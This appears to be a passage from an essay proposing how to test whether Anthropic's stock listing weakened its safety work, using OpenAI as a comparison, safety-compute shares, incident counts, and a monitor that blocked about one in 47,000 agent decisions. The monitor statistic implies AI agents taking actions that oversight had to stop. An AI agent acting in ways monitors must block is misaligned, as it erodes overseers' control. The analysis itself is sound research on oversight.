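| Departures of safety researchers | Rise at Anthropic once staff can sell shares | Rise no more than at OpenAI | Rise wherever rivals offer more |

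Anthropic is compared with OpenAI here, just as the buyout study compared bought-out workplaces with others. If the share of research computing used for safety falls from 6 to 5 percent at Anthropic but from 6 to 3 percent at OpenAI, Anthropic's listing may have protected its safety spending.

Anthropic already has some of these records. In August its monitoring system blocked about one in 47,000 decisions by its research and engineering agents, according to Business Today. This is the closest any developer has come to publishing an injury rate, because it counts events in proportion to the work done. But a stricter monitor blocks more, so researchers would have to run the same monitor on records from both periods. Anthropic would also need to recover its computing shares from before June, and OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures. Both companies have promised to let outside evaluators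 work inside them, and those evaluators could collect the data if they got enough access.

Serious incidents would be the best safety outcome to compare, but there are too few. If Anthropic normally had four in six months, it would have six or more about 21 percent of the time by chance, and eight or more about 5 percent of the time. Even a doubling would therefore be barely distinguishable from chance.

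OpenAI is also an imperfect control, because the two companies watch each other. If listing led Anthropic to take more risks, OpenAI might follow, and the difference between them would vanish even though listing had made both more dangerous. In the race model, a shrinking lead has this effect. The order of events can help identify the cause. If Anthropic cuts its testing shortly before it reports quarterly results and OpenAI cuts its own a month later, the pressure probably started with the stock market.

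When OpenAI lists, Anthropic will already have been public for some time and can serve as the comparison. If OpenAI then changes in the same way Anthropic did after November 2026, the pattern would be much harder to explain by chance. SpaceX's listing in June 2026 is another case, though xAI starts with so little published safety work that it has less to cut.
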